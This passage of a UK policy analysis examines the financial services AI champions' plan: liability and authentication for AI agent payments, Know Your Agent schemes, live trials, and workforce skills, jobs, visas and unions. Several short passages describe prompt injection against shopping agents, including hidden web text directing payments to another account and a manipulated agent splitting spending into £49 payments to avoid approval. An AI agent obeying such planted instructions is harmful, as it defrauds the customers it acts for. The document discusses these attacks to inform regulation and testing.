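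Retailers are no clearer about the answer. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports a survey in which 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers said who should pay if an agent spent £2,000 when its user had asked it only to research options. The most common answer, given by 24%, was that it depends on the circumstances and contracts. Another 21% said the cost should be shared, 18% chose the AI company, 15% the payment provider and 13% the consumer. Only 9% chose the merchant, as might be expected from respondents who work for merchants. Yet 41% were very confident that they understood the liability rules.

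### Liability and disputes

New rules would have to settle who refunds the customer first and who ultimately bears the cost, since these may be different parties.

If the bank refunds the customer first, as it does for a stolen card, she gets her money quickly. The bank can then pursue the developer, but the two may have no contract, and the developer may be a start-up on another continent. This gives the bank a good reason to refuse payments from agents it does not know. Albu reported that the FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept such payments at all. But Freshfields suggests the Consumer Duty may effectively require banks to accommodate customers who want to pay this way. The FCA should resolve this soon, because banks can't currently tell whether refusing these payments would breach the duty.

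Developers could pay for their agents' mistakes, which would put the cost on the people who can fix the software. This works less well when the customer has built her own agent from free software, or when the developer has no money.

Some American banks have made customers liable for losses from agent payments. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) reports that under Citi's new terms, customers who give an outside agent access to their account bear the losses, even if they are hacked. British banks would find this harder to copy, because they generally can't contract out of their duty to refund consumers for unauthorised payments.

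Pinsent Masons suggest first establishing what the customer authorised the agent to do, then checking whether each payment stayed within that authority. The company that deployed the agent might bear some responsibility for payments outside it. This test would deal with the £220 flight, but not with a £199 flight that has a 14-hour stopover, which is within the limit though it may be nothing like what the customer wanted.

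Any such test needs a reliable record of the customer's instruction. American Express has gone furthest on this. In April 2026 it launched cover for errors by registered agents, but only for eligible customers in the United States. The cover depends on a record of what the customer intended.

Criminals can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads. A web page might contain text, invisible to people, that tells agents to send a "booking deposit" to another account. Pinsent Masons expect that the reimbursement scheme for bank transfers will need to cover these cases. The authorities would then have to decide how much of the cost should be paid by a developer whose software had a known weakness, or by a shopping site that carelessly hosted a listing with hidden instructions. Banks can already delay a payment for up to 72 hours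 when they reasonably suspect this kind of fraud and need more time to contact the customer. A delay could stop a fake booking, but it might also make the customer miss a genuine fare.

### Know Your Agent

Banks have to check who their customers are, and "Know Your Agent" would apply the same idea to software. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review separates the identity of the person who gave the authority from the agent's own identity, and a firm has to establish both so that it can tell who is acting, for whom and with what permission. Britain has no agreed definition of an agent's identity.

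Merchants could easily consult a public register of approved agents, but somebody would have to pay for it and decide what approval means. Card networks could keep their own lists, as American Express does. This would be faster, but it would give them power over which developers can compete. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned of "walled gardens" if AI companies and payment systems each develop their own protocols.

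A third approach is for the agent to carry credentials. AgentKit, from the identity company World and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets a verified person lend a digital identity to an agent. The merchant then knows that a human is behind the agent, which helps against bots that buy up concert tickets, but still doesn't know how well the agent follows instructions.

Hong Kong has started testing ‘Know Your Agent’ controls in payments, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026). British standards will presumably have to work with foreign ones, since people often buy from merchants abroad.

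Like an assurance certificate, an identity check can go out of date when the developer replaces the model. It also offers little protection against manipulation, because an agent that follows hidden instructions still has its genuine credentials. The champions' proposal covers the identity of agents but not of merchants, so it doesn't address cases like the fake airline. For bank transfers, an agent could at least use Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name on the account matches the name the payer entered, and stop if it doesn't.

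### Authentication between machines

Under the current rules on strong customer authentication, a bank generally has to check two of three things when someone pays online: something the customer knows, something she has, and something she is, such as a fingerprint, which an AI agent lacks. The customer could approve each of the agent's payments on her phone, which is safe but defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

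Pinsent Masons describe an alternative in which the customer proves her identity once and the agent receives a token limited in time and scope. For the flight, the token might allow one payment of up to £200 to an airline before Friday. The bank or card network could then automatically block a payment of £220, which would avoid a dispute afterwards.

A broad token gives much weaker protection. If the customer lets an agent spend £500 a month on anything for the house, and it needs her approval only for payments above £50, a manipulated agent could make ten payments of £49. She would lose £490 without receiving a request for approval. A limit on the number of payments to new merchants and an alert after each one would help. She also needs to be able to cancel the permission at any time and have every company involved act on the cancellation at once.

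Shoppers seem to want this sort of control. Research by the payments company Worldpay, cited by The Payments Association, found that 31% of UK shoppers would let an agent shop for them, while 68% wanted full control over what it bought and 58% considered it essential to be able to cancel within 24 hours. A standard that covers only payments can't provide that option for the flight, because the usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase does not cover air tickets. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* cites the company's own research, which found people far more comfortable with AI changing or cancelling existing payments than arranging new ones.

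The industry has not waited for the champions' standards. A merchant already has at least eight systems to consider:

| System | What it handles |
|---|---|
| American Express ACE | Registration of agents, card tokens and records of the customer's intentions |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Tokens for agents and evidence of what the customer wanted |
| UnionPay APOP | Agents' identity, consent and payment authorisation |
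| Visa Agentic Ready | Card tokens, passkeys and biometric checks |
| Google AP2 | Signed records of what the customer has authorised |
| OpenAI ACP | Orders and checkout between agents and shops |
| Stripe MPP | Small and recurring payments by agents, and refunds |
| Coinbase x402 | Automatic small payments for online services |

Some of these systems work together, because a signed instruction from one could accompany a card token from another. But 39% of the retailers in the survey were unsure which standards to adopt, making this the most common obstacle. If customers' agents were split evenly between two standards, a small shop that could afford to support only one would turn away half of them. The interoperable standards the champions want could fix this if the companies behind the existing systems agree to use them.

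AI agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. If the airline's site takes £180 but fails to send a confirmation, an agent might try twice more and spend £540 in total. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number, so that the payment system processes it only once. A common standard should require this of every participant, since a single one that leaves out the number can cause duplicate payments.

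### The Treasury's consultation

The champions wanted the government to use an "upcoming" consultation on payment services to help establish the framework. The government published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) on 14 July, the same day the champions' plan came out. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026).

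In the paper, the government accepts that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use. In Question 15, it asks how the regulations should adapt and suggests authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments as possible areas for change. The paper contains no firm proposal written for agents and does not use the term "Know Your Agent".

Two of the broader reforms could still help. The government will revoke the detailed authentication rules in the regulations so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. It also plans a new right of access for variable recurring payments. With these, a customer sets up a permission once and an open-banking provider starts a series of payments under it. Having the bank hold the customer's limit would remove much of the doubt about the £220 flight. But a permission for an agent that may buy from any shop is far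 harder to define than one for a single regular payee, such as an energy supplier.

The FCA had already promised in March to consider whether agentic payments needed new or different regulation, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). In October it was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported. These four topics overlap heavily with the champions' three parts. The FCA also intends to hold an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology companies.

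UK Finance, the banks' trade body, argued against premature regulation of agents in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025). This makes some sense while eight systems compete and few people use any of them. But the question of who refunds a customer does not depend on which system wins, so the government could settle that first and leave the technical standards until later.

Work on Recommendation 10 has begun. The government has consulted, and the FCA is working on a framework. The consultation would have happened without the champions, but they also recommended a wider set of standards, led at first by industry, perhaps with the Centre for Finance, Innovation and Technology as a neutral convenor. As of early December 2026, no convenor or draft standard for that work could be confirmed. The Payments Association had expected a government response in the last quarter of 2026 and FCA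 policy statements in 2027 and 2028. On that timetable, some of the rules would arrive after the champions' terms end in July 2027.

### The live trials

The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox opened on 13 July to a second group of firms, which will finish on 31 December. This round focuses on payments and shopping by AI agents, and the FCA received a record number of applications for it. AI Live Testing also covers agentic payments, and GoCardless, which collects payments for businesses, is taking part.

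The best-known result so far is an order of nine small pizzas, which TrueLayer announced on 27 November as Britain's first agentic payment made directly from a bank account. The demonstration involved the restaurant chain Papa Johns and banks including Lloyds and NatWest. The customer had linked a bank account to a Papa Johns account. *An AI Agent Just Bought Nine Pizzas With No Card* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a group told the chain's ordering agent about the occasion and their diets, and it suggested flavours and quantities. After they confirmed the order, the agent requested payment from a Lloyds account within limits agreed with the bank beforehand.

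TrueLayer's Francesco Simoneschi said, "Today it's pizza. Tomorrow it's everything else" (Dina, 2026, *Papa John's AI agent pays from a bank account*). The payment worked, and it showed that a bank can enforce the limit without sharing a card number or password. But the trial avoided most of the difficulties in recommendation 10. People approved the order before the agent paid, so their consent was hardly in doubt, and there was only one possible merchant. Neely points out that the agent belonged to Papa Johns, which makes it closer to a sales channel than to a buyer's assistant. Lloyds, which employs Dhawan, is also gaining early experience in a market whose rules he is helping to shape.

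None of the card networks' systems had produced meaningful numbers of agent purchases at British shops by about the spring of 2026, when The Payments Association wrote its report. Visa included Britain in the first stage of its agent payments programme in March, with tests involving Barclays, HSBC UK, Nationwide and Revolut. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025, but according to the association, the live tests were in Latin America and parts of Asia. Mastercard does not appear to have published any results from Britain.

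Estimates of current use vary widely. In the association's survey, 58% of retailers believed that agents had already bought something from them, though only 27% were sure, and shops have no standard way to recognise an agent. According to Neely, Uber counted four rides and about 500 food deliveries booked by outside agents in the week of Halloween, or about one in 635,000 of its roughly 320 million rides and orders.

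Agents have made so few real purchases that the authorities will learn about failures only if somebody tests for them. The FCA could ask firms in its next group to give an agent a £200 limit, then offer it a £195 fare with a £25 baggage fee, a fake airline, and a page with hidden instructions. In another test, the customer could withdraw permission halfway through a purchase. The firms would report how often the agent paid wrongly, which company noticed, and how long the customer waited for a refund.

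## Skills, jobs and visas

Many of the safeguards in Rees and Dhawan's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* depend on someone at a financial firm noticing when an AI system is wrong. Recommendations 7 to 9 are about finding and training such people. Rees and Dhawan argue that, besides engineers and data scientists, firms need leaders, risk managers, lawyers and front-line employees who understand AI well enough to use and govern it, and deeper expertise in model risk management. They do not estimate how many of these people firms lack. For evidence, they cite the Financial Services Skills Commission.

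### What the Skills Commission found

The Commission is an independent, non-profit body with about 50 member firms, which together employ almost 300,000 people. An earlier industry group, the Financial Services Skills Taskforce, recommended setting up an "employer-led" commission.

In November 2025 Lucy Rigby asked the Commission to study how AI and other technologies would change financial firms over the next five to ten years. HM Treasury's *Letter from the Economic Secretary to the Treasury* (2025) requests an assessment of the effects on the workforce, growth and customers, and of the skills firms will need. It also requests "a clear plan of how to build the skills", with a cost-benefit analysis where appropriate. The Treasury's deadline is mid-2027, but the Commission expects to finish by early 2027.

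The first part came out in May 2026. The Financial Services Skills Commission's *A Workforce Transformed* (2026) draws on interviews with 53 people, 12 roundtables with 137 attendees and a review of more than 200 documents. Lloyds was one of four organisations that supported the work. Its main finding is that 30% to 50% of the tasks in most jobs will gradually be automated.

The numbers behind this come from the consultancy KPMG. Its AI system divided 30 common roles into tasks, estimated how much of each task today's technology could automate, and weighted each estimate by the task's share of the job. The table applies this method to an imaginary analyst, using KPMG's average scores and invented shares of the job.

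| Task | Share of the job | Automation potential | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and presentations | 40% | 45% | 18.0% |
| Identifying risks and trends | 30% | 36% | 10.8% |
| Serving clients | 30% | 14% | 4.2% |
| Whole job | 100% | | 33.0% |

A bank with 300 such analysts might cut 100 of them, or keep them all and take on more clients, and the score can't show which. The score is also an AI system's estimate of what AI could do, and the Commission calls it indicative. The published figures are hard to reconcile, because only three of KPMG's 20 groups of tasks score above 30%, yet nearly all of the roles do.

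The Commission also estimates that the industry could lose 452,000 of its 784,000 highly skilled workers by 2035. This is mostly ordinary turnover and has little to do with AI. About 125,000 will retire, 47,000 will stop working for other reasons, and 280,000 will move to other industries. On current trends, graduates and apprentices would fill about 165,000 of the vacancies. The calculation assumes that the industry still employs about a million people in 2035, so the shortage will be smaller if AI reduces the number of jobs.

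Most of the expected staff losses are to other industries, so keeping people may be as important as training them. In November 2026 Rigby commissioned a study of why financial firms lose technology staff, according to EconoTimes' *UK Treasury Commissions Study of Skills Retention in Financial Services* (2026). Progress Together, a membership body concerned with social background in finance, will lead the study, and the government expects results before the Chancellor's 2027 Mansion House speech.

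### What firms promise in the Skills Compact

Recommendation 7 is for the Treasury and the Commission to persuade more firms to join the Financial Services Skills Compact, a voluntary agreement launched on 13 July, the day before the champions' plan came out. Each firm promises to:

- train its whole UK workforce in AI and other critical skills over a rolling three-year period
- maintain or expand structured routes in for new recruits, such as apprenticeships
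- make one senior executive responsible for closing skills gaps
- publish its progress every year.

HM Treasury's *Financial Services Skills Compact* (2026) lists 22 signatories at launch and eight supporting organisations. FinTech Global's *Can the Skills Compact keep UK finance globally competitive?* (2026) reports that the signatories employ more than 250,000 people, about a quarter of the industry. Lloyds was among them but Starling was not. Firms can join at any time, so Starling may have signed since, but if it hasn't, Rees is asking other firms to make a promise her own bank has not made.

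The definitions in the full text of the *Financial Services Skills Compact* make the first promise fairly easy to keep. An employee counts as "upskilled" after one piece of training of any length. The training is supposed to be meaningful, and compulsory courses do not count. Each firm chooses up to five critical skills, including AI, and training in any one of them is enough. A bank could therefore report 100% after giving a tenth of its staff an AI course and everyone else a short module on teamwork. The Compact encourages firms to publish a breakdown by skill but does not require one.

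The second promise has a less obvious weakness, which is that the Compact measures it as a percentage of a firm's workforce, although firms must also report how many people they recruit through these routes. For example, a bank with 20,000 employees might take on 200 graduates a year, or 1%. If it cut its workforce to 16,000 and its graduate intake to 160, it would still be at 1% and could say it had maintained the route. Since the worry about AI is that firms will shrink and hire fewer beginners, the Commission should publish the number of recruits next to the percentage.

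Firms supply their own data and must explain to the Commission how they produced it. The Commission will then publish each firm's progress by name. This puts some pressure on laggards, but the Compact provides for no audits or penalties. The Commission is also close to the firms it reports on. The Financial Services Skills Commission's *Letter from FSSC to Economic Secretary*, which proposed the agreement, suggested that a steering group of the Commission's own members should develop the terms.

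The first reports, due on 30 November 2026, contain only targets and baselines. Firms will not have to report a year's progress until 30 November 2027, four months after the champions' terms end. Recommendation 7 has begun, since the Compact exists and includes some of the largest employers. The next test is whether small firms join, because large ones already have training departments.

### What a skills plan would need

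In Recommendation 8, the champions said the Treasury should "explore the development of" an AI skills plan for the whole sector. Rigby had asked the Commission for nearly the same thing eight months earlier, so work had already begun. The champions usefully added that the plan should cover boards, specialists and front-line teams, include schools and universities, and give people of all backgrounds and regions fair access to retraining.

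A skills plan would first have to give numbers for different kinds of worker to be more useful than a list of courses. The Commission's earlier research found that only about 1.5% of the workforce, or 15,000 people in an industry of a million, needs specialist technical AI skills. Nearly everyone else needs to use AI tools competently and recognise a bad answer.

The plan should also describe what people must be able to do after training, and how a firm would check. A board member might have to explain which decisions the bank has handed to AI and when it would switch a system off. An insurer could test claims handlers by slipping 20 wrong recommendations into a week's work and counting how many they catch. If they catch five, the problem may be their training, or it may be that they have only 84 seconds for each claim, which no course would fix.

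Training beginners is harder. Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing reconciliations and first drafts, tasks that firms are now automating. The Commission found that new recruits are taking longer to become fully competent. Several firms worried about losing the traditional career path, and one admitted that it did not yet know what work early-career staff should do. Trainees could work through some cases by hand before seeing the AI's answer. This is slower, so a firm that does it spends time that its competitors can save by hiring the people it has trained.

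Somebody also has to pay for the time people spend training. Ten hours each for a million people, at £25 an hour in wages, would cost £250 million before course fees. A plan would also have to include people whose jobs disappear. The Commission's members have found it difficult to expand retraining beyond small pilot groups, and the Compact does not require firms to retrain people before making them redundant.

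### Visas for specialists and their families

Recommendation 9 covers the small group of specialists that firms want to recruit from abroad. The champions single out the Global Talent visa, which is for leaders and potential leaders in fields such as research and digital technology. Applicants do not need a job offer, but most need an approved body to endorse them.

According to feedback the champions received, the process works well for the main applicant but is slower and more complicated for partners and children. Families often have to use separate pathways, and a partner may have to wait before starting work. Partners can take almost any job once they have a visa under this route, so the delay probably comes mainly from getting the visa. The champions suggest faster processing, lower costs, less paperwork and possibly aligning the dependants' route with the main applicant's.

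Cost is a good reason to focus on families. At 2025 rates, each person paid £766 to apply, plus an annual health surcharge of £1,035 for an adult or £776 for a child, with the whole surcharge due in advance. For a five-year visa, a couple with two children would have paid:

| | Application | Health surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist | £766 | £5,175 | £5,941 |
| Partner | £766 | £5,175 | £5,941 |
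| Two children | £1,532 | £7,760 | £9,292 |
| Family | £3,064 | £18,110 | £21,174 |

The family accounts for 72% of the bill. A large bank can easily reimburse this, but a start-up may not be able to. Reducing the fees would cost the government money, and other industries would want the same treatment. Processing a family's applications together and deciding them on the same day would be cheaper and would directly address the complaint about delays.

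The Treasury can argue for such changes, but the Home Office runs the visa system. Only a change to the Immigration Rules, the fees or the time that families wait would count as delivery, not a campaign to advertise existing visas. Firms told the Commission in interviews that they can look for scarce skills in other countries, so without such a change, a specialist who can't easily move to London may end up doing the same job for the same bank from abroad.

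### AI and jobs in British banks

Financial services has employed about a million people in Britain since the early 1990s, including through the arrival of online banking. But highly skilled roles rose from 53% of those jobs in 2005 to 75% in 2025, while clerical and sales jobs declined.

The number of people employed by the Financial Services Skills Commission's members fell by 5% in 2025. The Commission says it is impossible to tell whether AI was responsible, because employers' national insurance costs had also risen and the world economy was unstable. Its *Annual Skills Report 2026* (2026) found that early-career employment had grown modestly. CDI's *Annual report on skills in the financial services sector* (2026) puts the increase at 2.5%, mainly through apprenticeships. Firms hired fewer graduates than the year before.

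Studies of the wider economy are more worrying for beginners. The Commission cites research from King's College London, which found that British firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5% on average, and junior positions by 5.8%. PwC found that jobs in highly exposed occupations grew by 38% between 2019 and 2024, but much of that period came before generative AI was widely available, so the King's College result is probably the better guide to what is happening now. In June techUK argued that there was not yet causal evidence of AI affecting entry-level hiring at scale. That is fair, but several years of graduates may have missed out on entry-level jobs by the time the evidence is conclusive.

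Forecasts are much less reliable than any of this, but some predict large job losses. Morgan Stanley expects AI to eliminate about 200,000 banking jobs across Europe, or 10%, by 2030. The City of London Corporation suggests automation could displace around 119,000 clerical workers in British financial and professional services by 2035, most of them women. Call centres are also at risk, and many are in parts of the country with few comparable employers.

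Lloyds reports that generative AI was worth about £50 million to it in 2025 and expects more than £100 million in 2026. In its case study of the bank, the Commission does not separate staff savings from other gains. It reports that 98% of employees have completed a module on working responsibly with AI and that everyone has a development goal related to AI. If Lloyds made the module compulsory, it would not count towards the Compact. The Commission also mentions Starling's AI assistant for customers, but gives no figures for the effect of AI on jobs at either bank.

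Employers disagree about how AI will affect jobs. One firm told the Commission, "There is nowhere where we'd expect to have more FTEs" (full-time equivalent staff). Another expected to move people into roles that do not exist yet. HSBC's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, acknowledged staff anxiety and urged employees not to resist the change, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI threatens to automate half of financial services tasks*.

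### Unions and the other champions' plans

Rees and Dhawan do not mention job losses or trade unions in their plan. They describe reskilling as a way to close skills gaps and keep the workforce competitive, and do not discuss what should happen to employees a firm no longer needs.

Some of the other sector champions went further. In June the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called for "pro-worker" adoption, in which AI adds to what people can do and creates new possibilities. *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026), which contains the government's summaries, and the government's response to the plans show how the sectors compare.

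| Sector | What the champion proposed for workers |
|---|---|
| Creative industries | AI should add to human work rather than displace it |
| Life sciences | Frameworks to protect workers, union-approved training, and people making the final decision in important processes |
| Digital and technologies | An alliance of employers and unions to protect entry-level jobs |
| Advanced manufacturing | A skills and culture campaign, from operators to managers |
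| Professional and business services | AI should add to professional expertise; no union role in the summary |
| Clean energy (interim) | Workforce capability named as a constraint; no union role in the summary |
| Financial services | Training, a skills plan and easier visas; no union role |

Finance is therefore not the only sector to leave unions out, and several of the other proposals are still only intentions. But the omission is harder to excuse in finance, which has many of the office jobs most exposed to AI. The champions also had five weeks after the government's response to add something before they published.

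The department said the champions had collectively consulted trade unions, but Rees and Dhawan describe talking to industry, regulators and trade bodies. The Commission interviewed Dominic Hook, a national officer at Unite, but its report does not set out the union's position, and the people it quotes by name are executives and a trade body's director. The official evidence therefore contains very little about what staff want, though it contains a good deal about what their employers expect.

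Involving staff would also help with the champions' main task. The department cites evidence that firms adopt technology faster and more effectively when workers have a say in how it is introduced. The Commission cites a 2025 study by the consultancy BCG, which found that only 7% of insurers had successfully expanded their use of AI across the business, and that the main obstacle was resistance from people and organisations, not the technology. Employees who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to tell their managers which parts of their work AI could do.

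The champions could fix this through an existing body, the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, to which the government has given £20 million. Mike Clancy, the leader of the union Prospect, co-chairs it with the digital champion, Katie Gallagher. The Alliance is starting with technology companies, but the department wants other sectors to copy it. Rees and Dhawan could ask for banks and insurers to be next, and invite Unite to help choose which entry-level jobs to redesign first.
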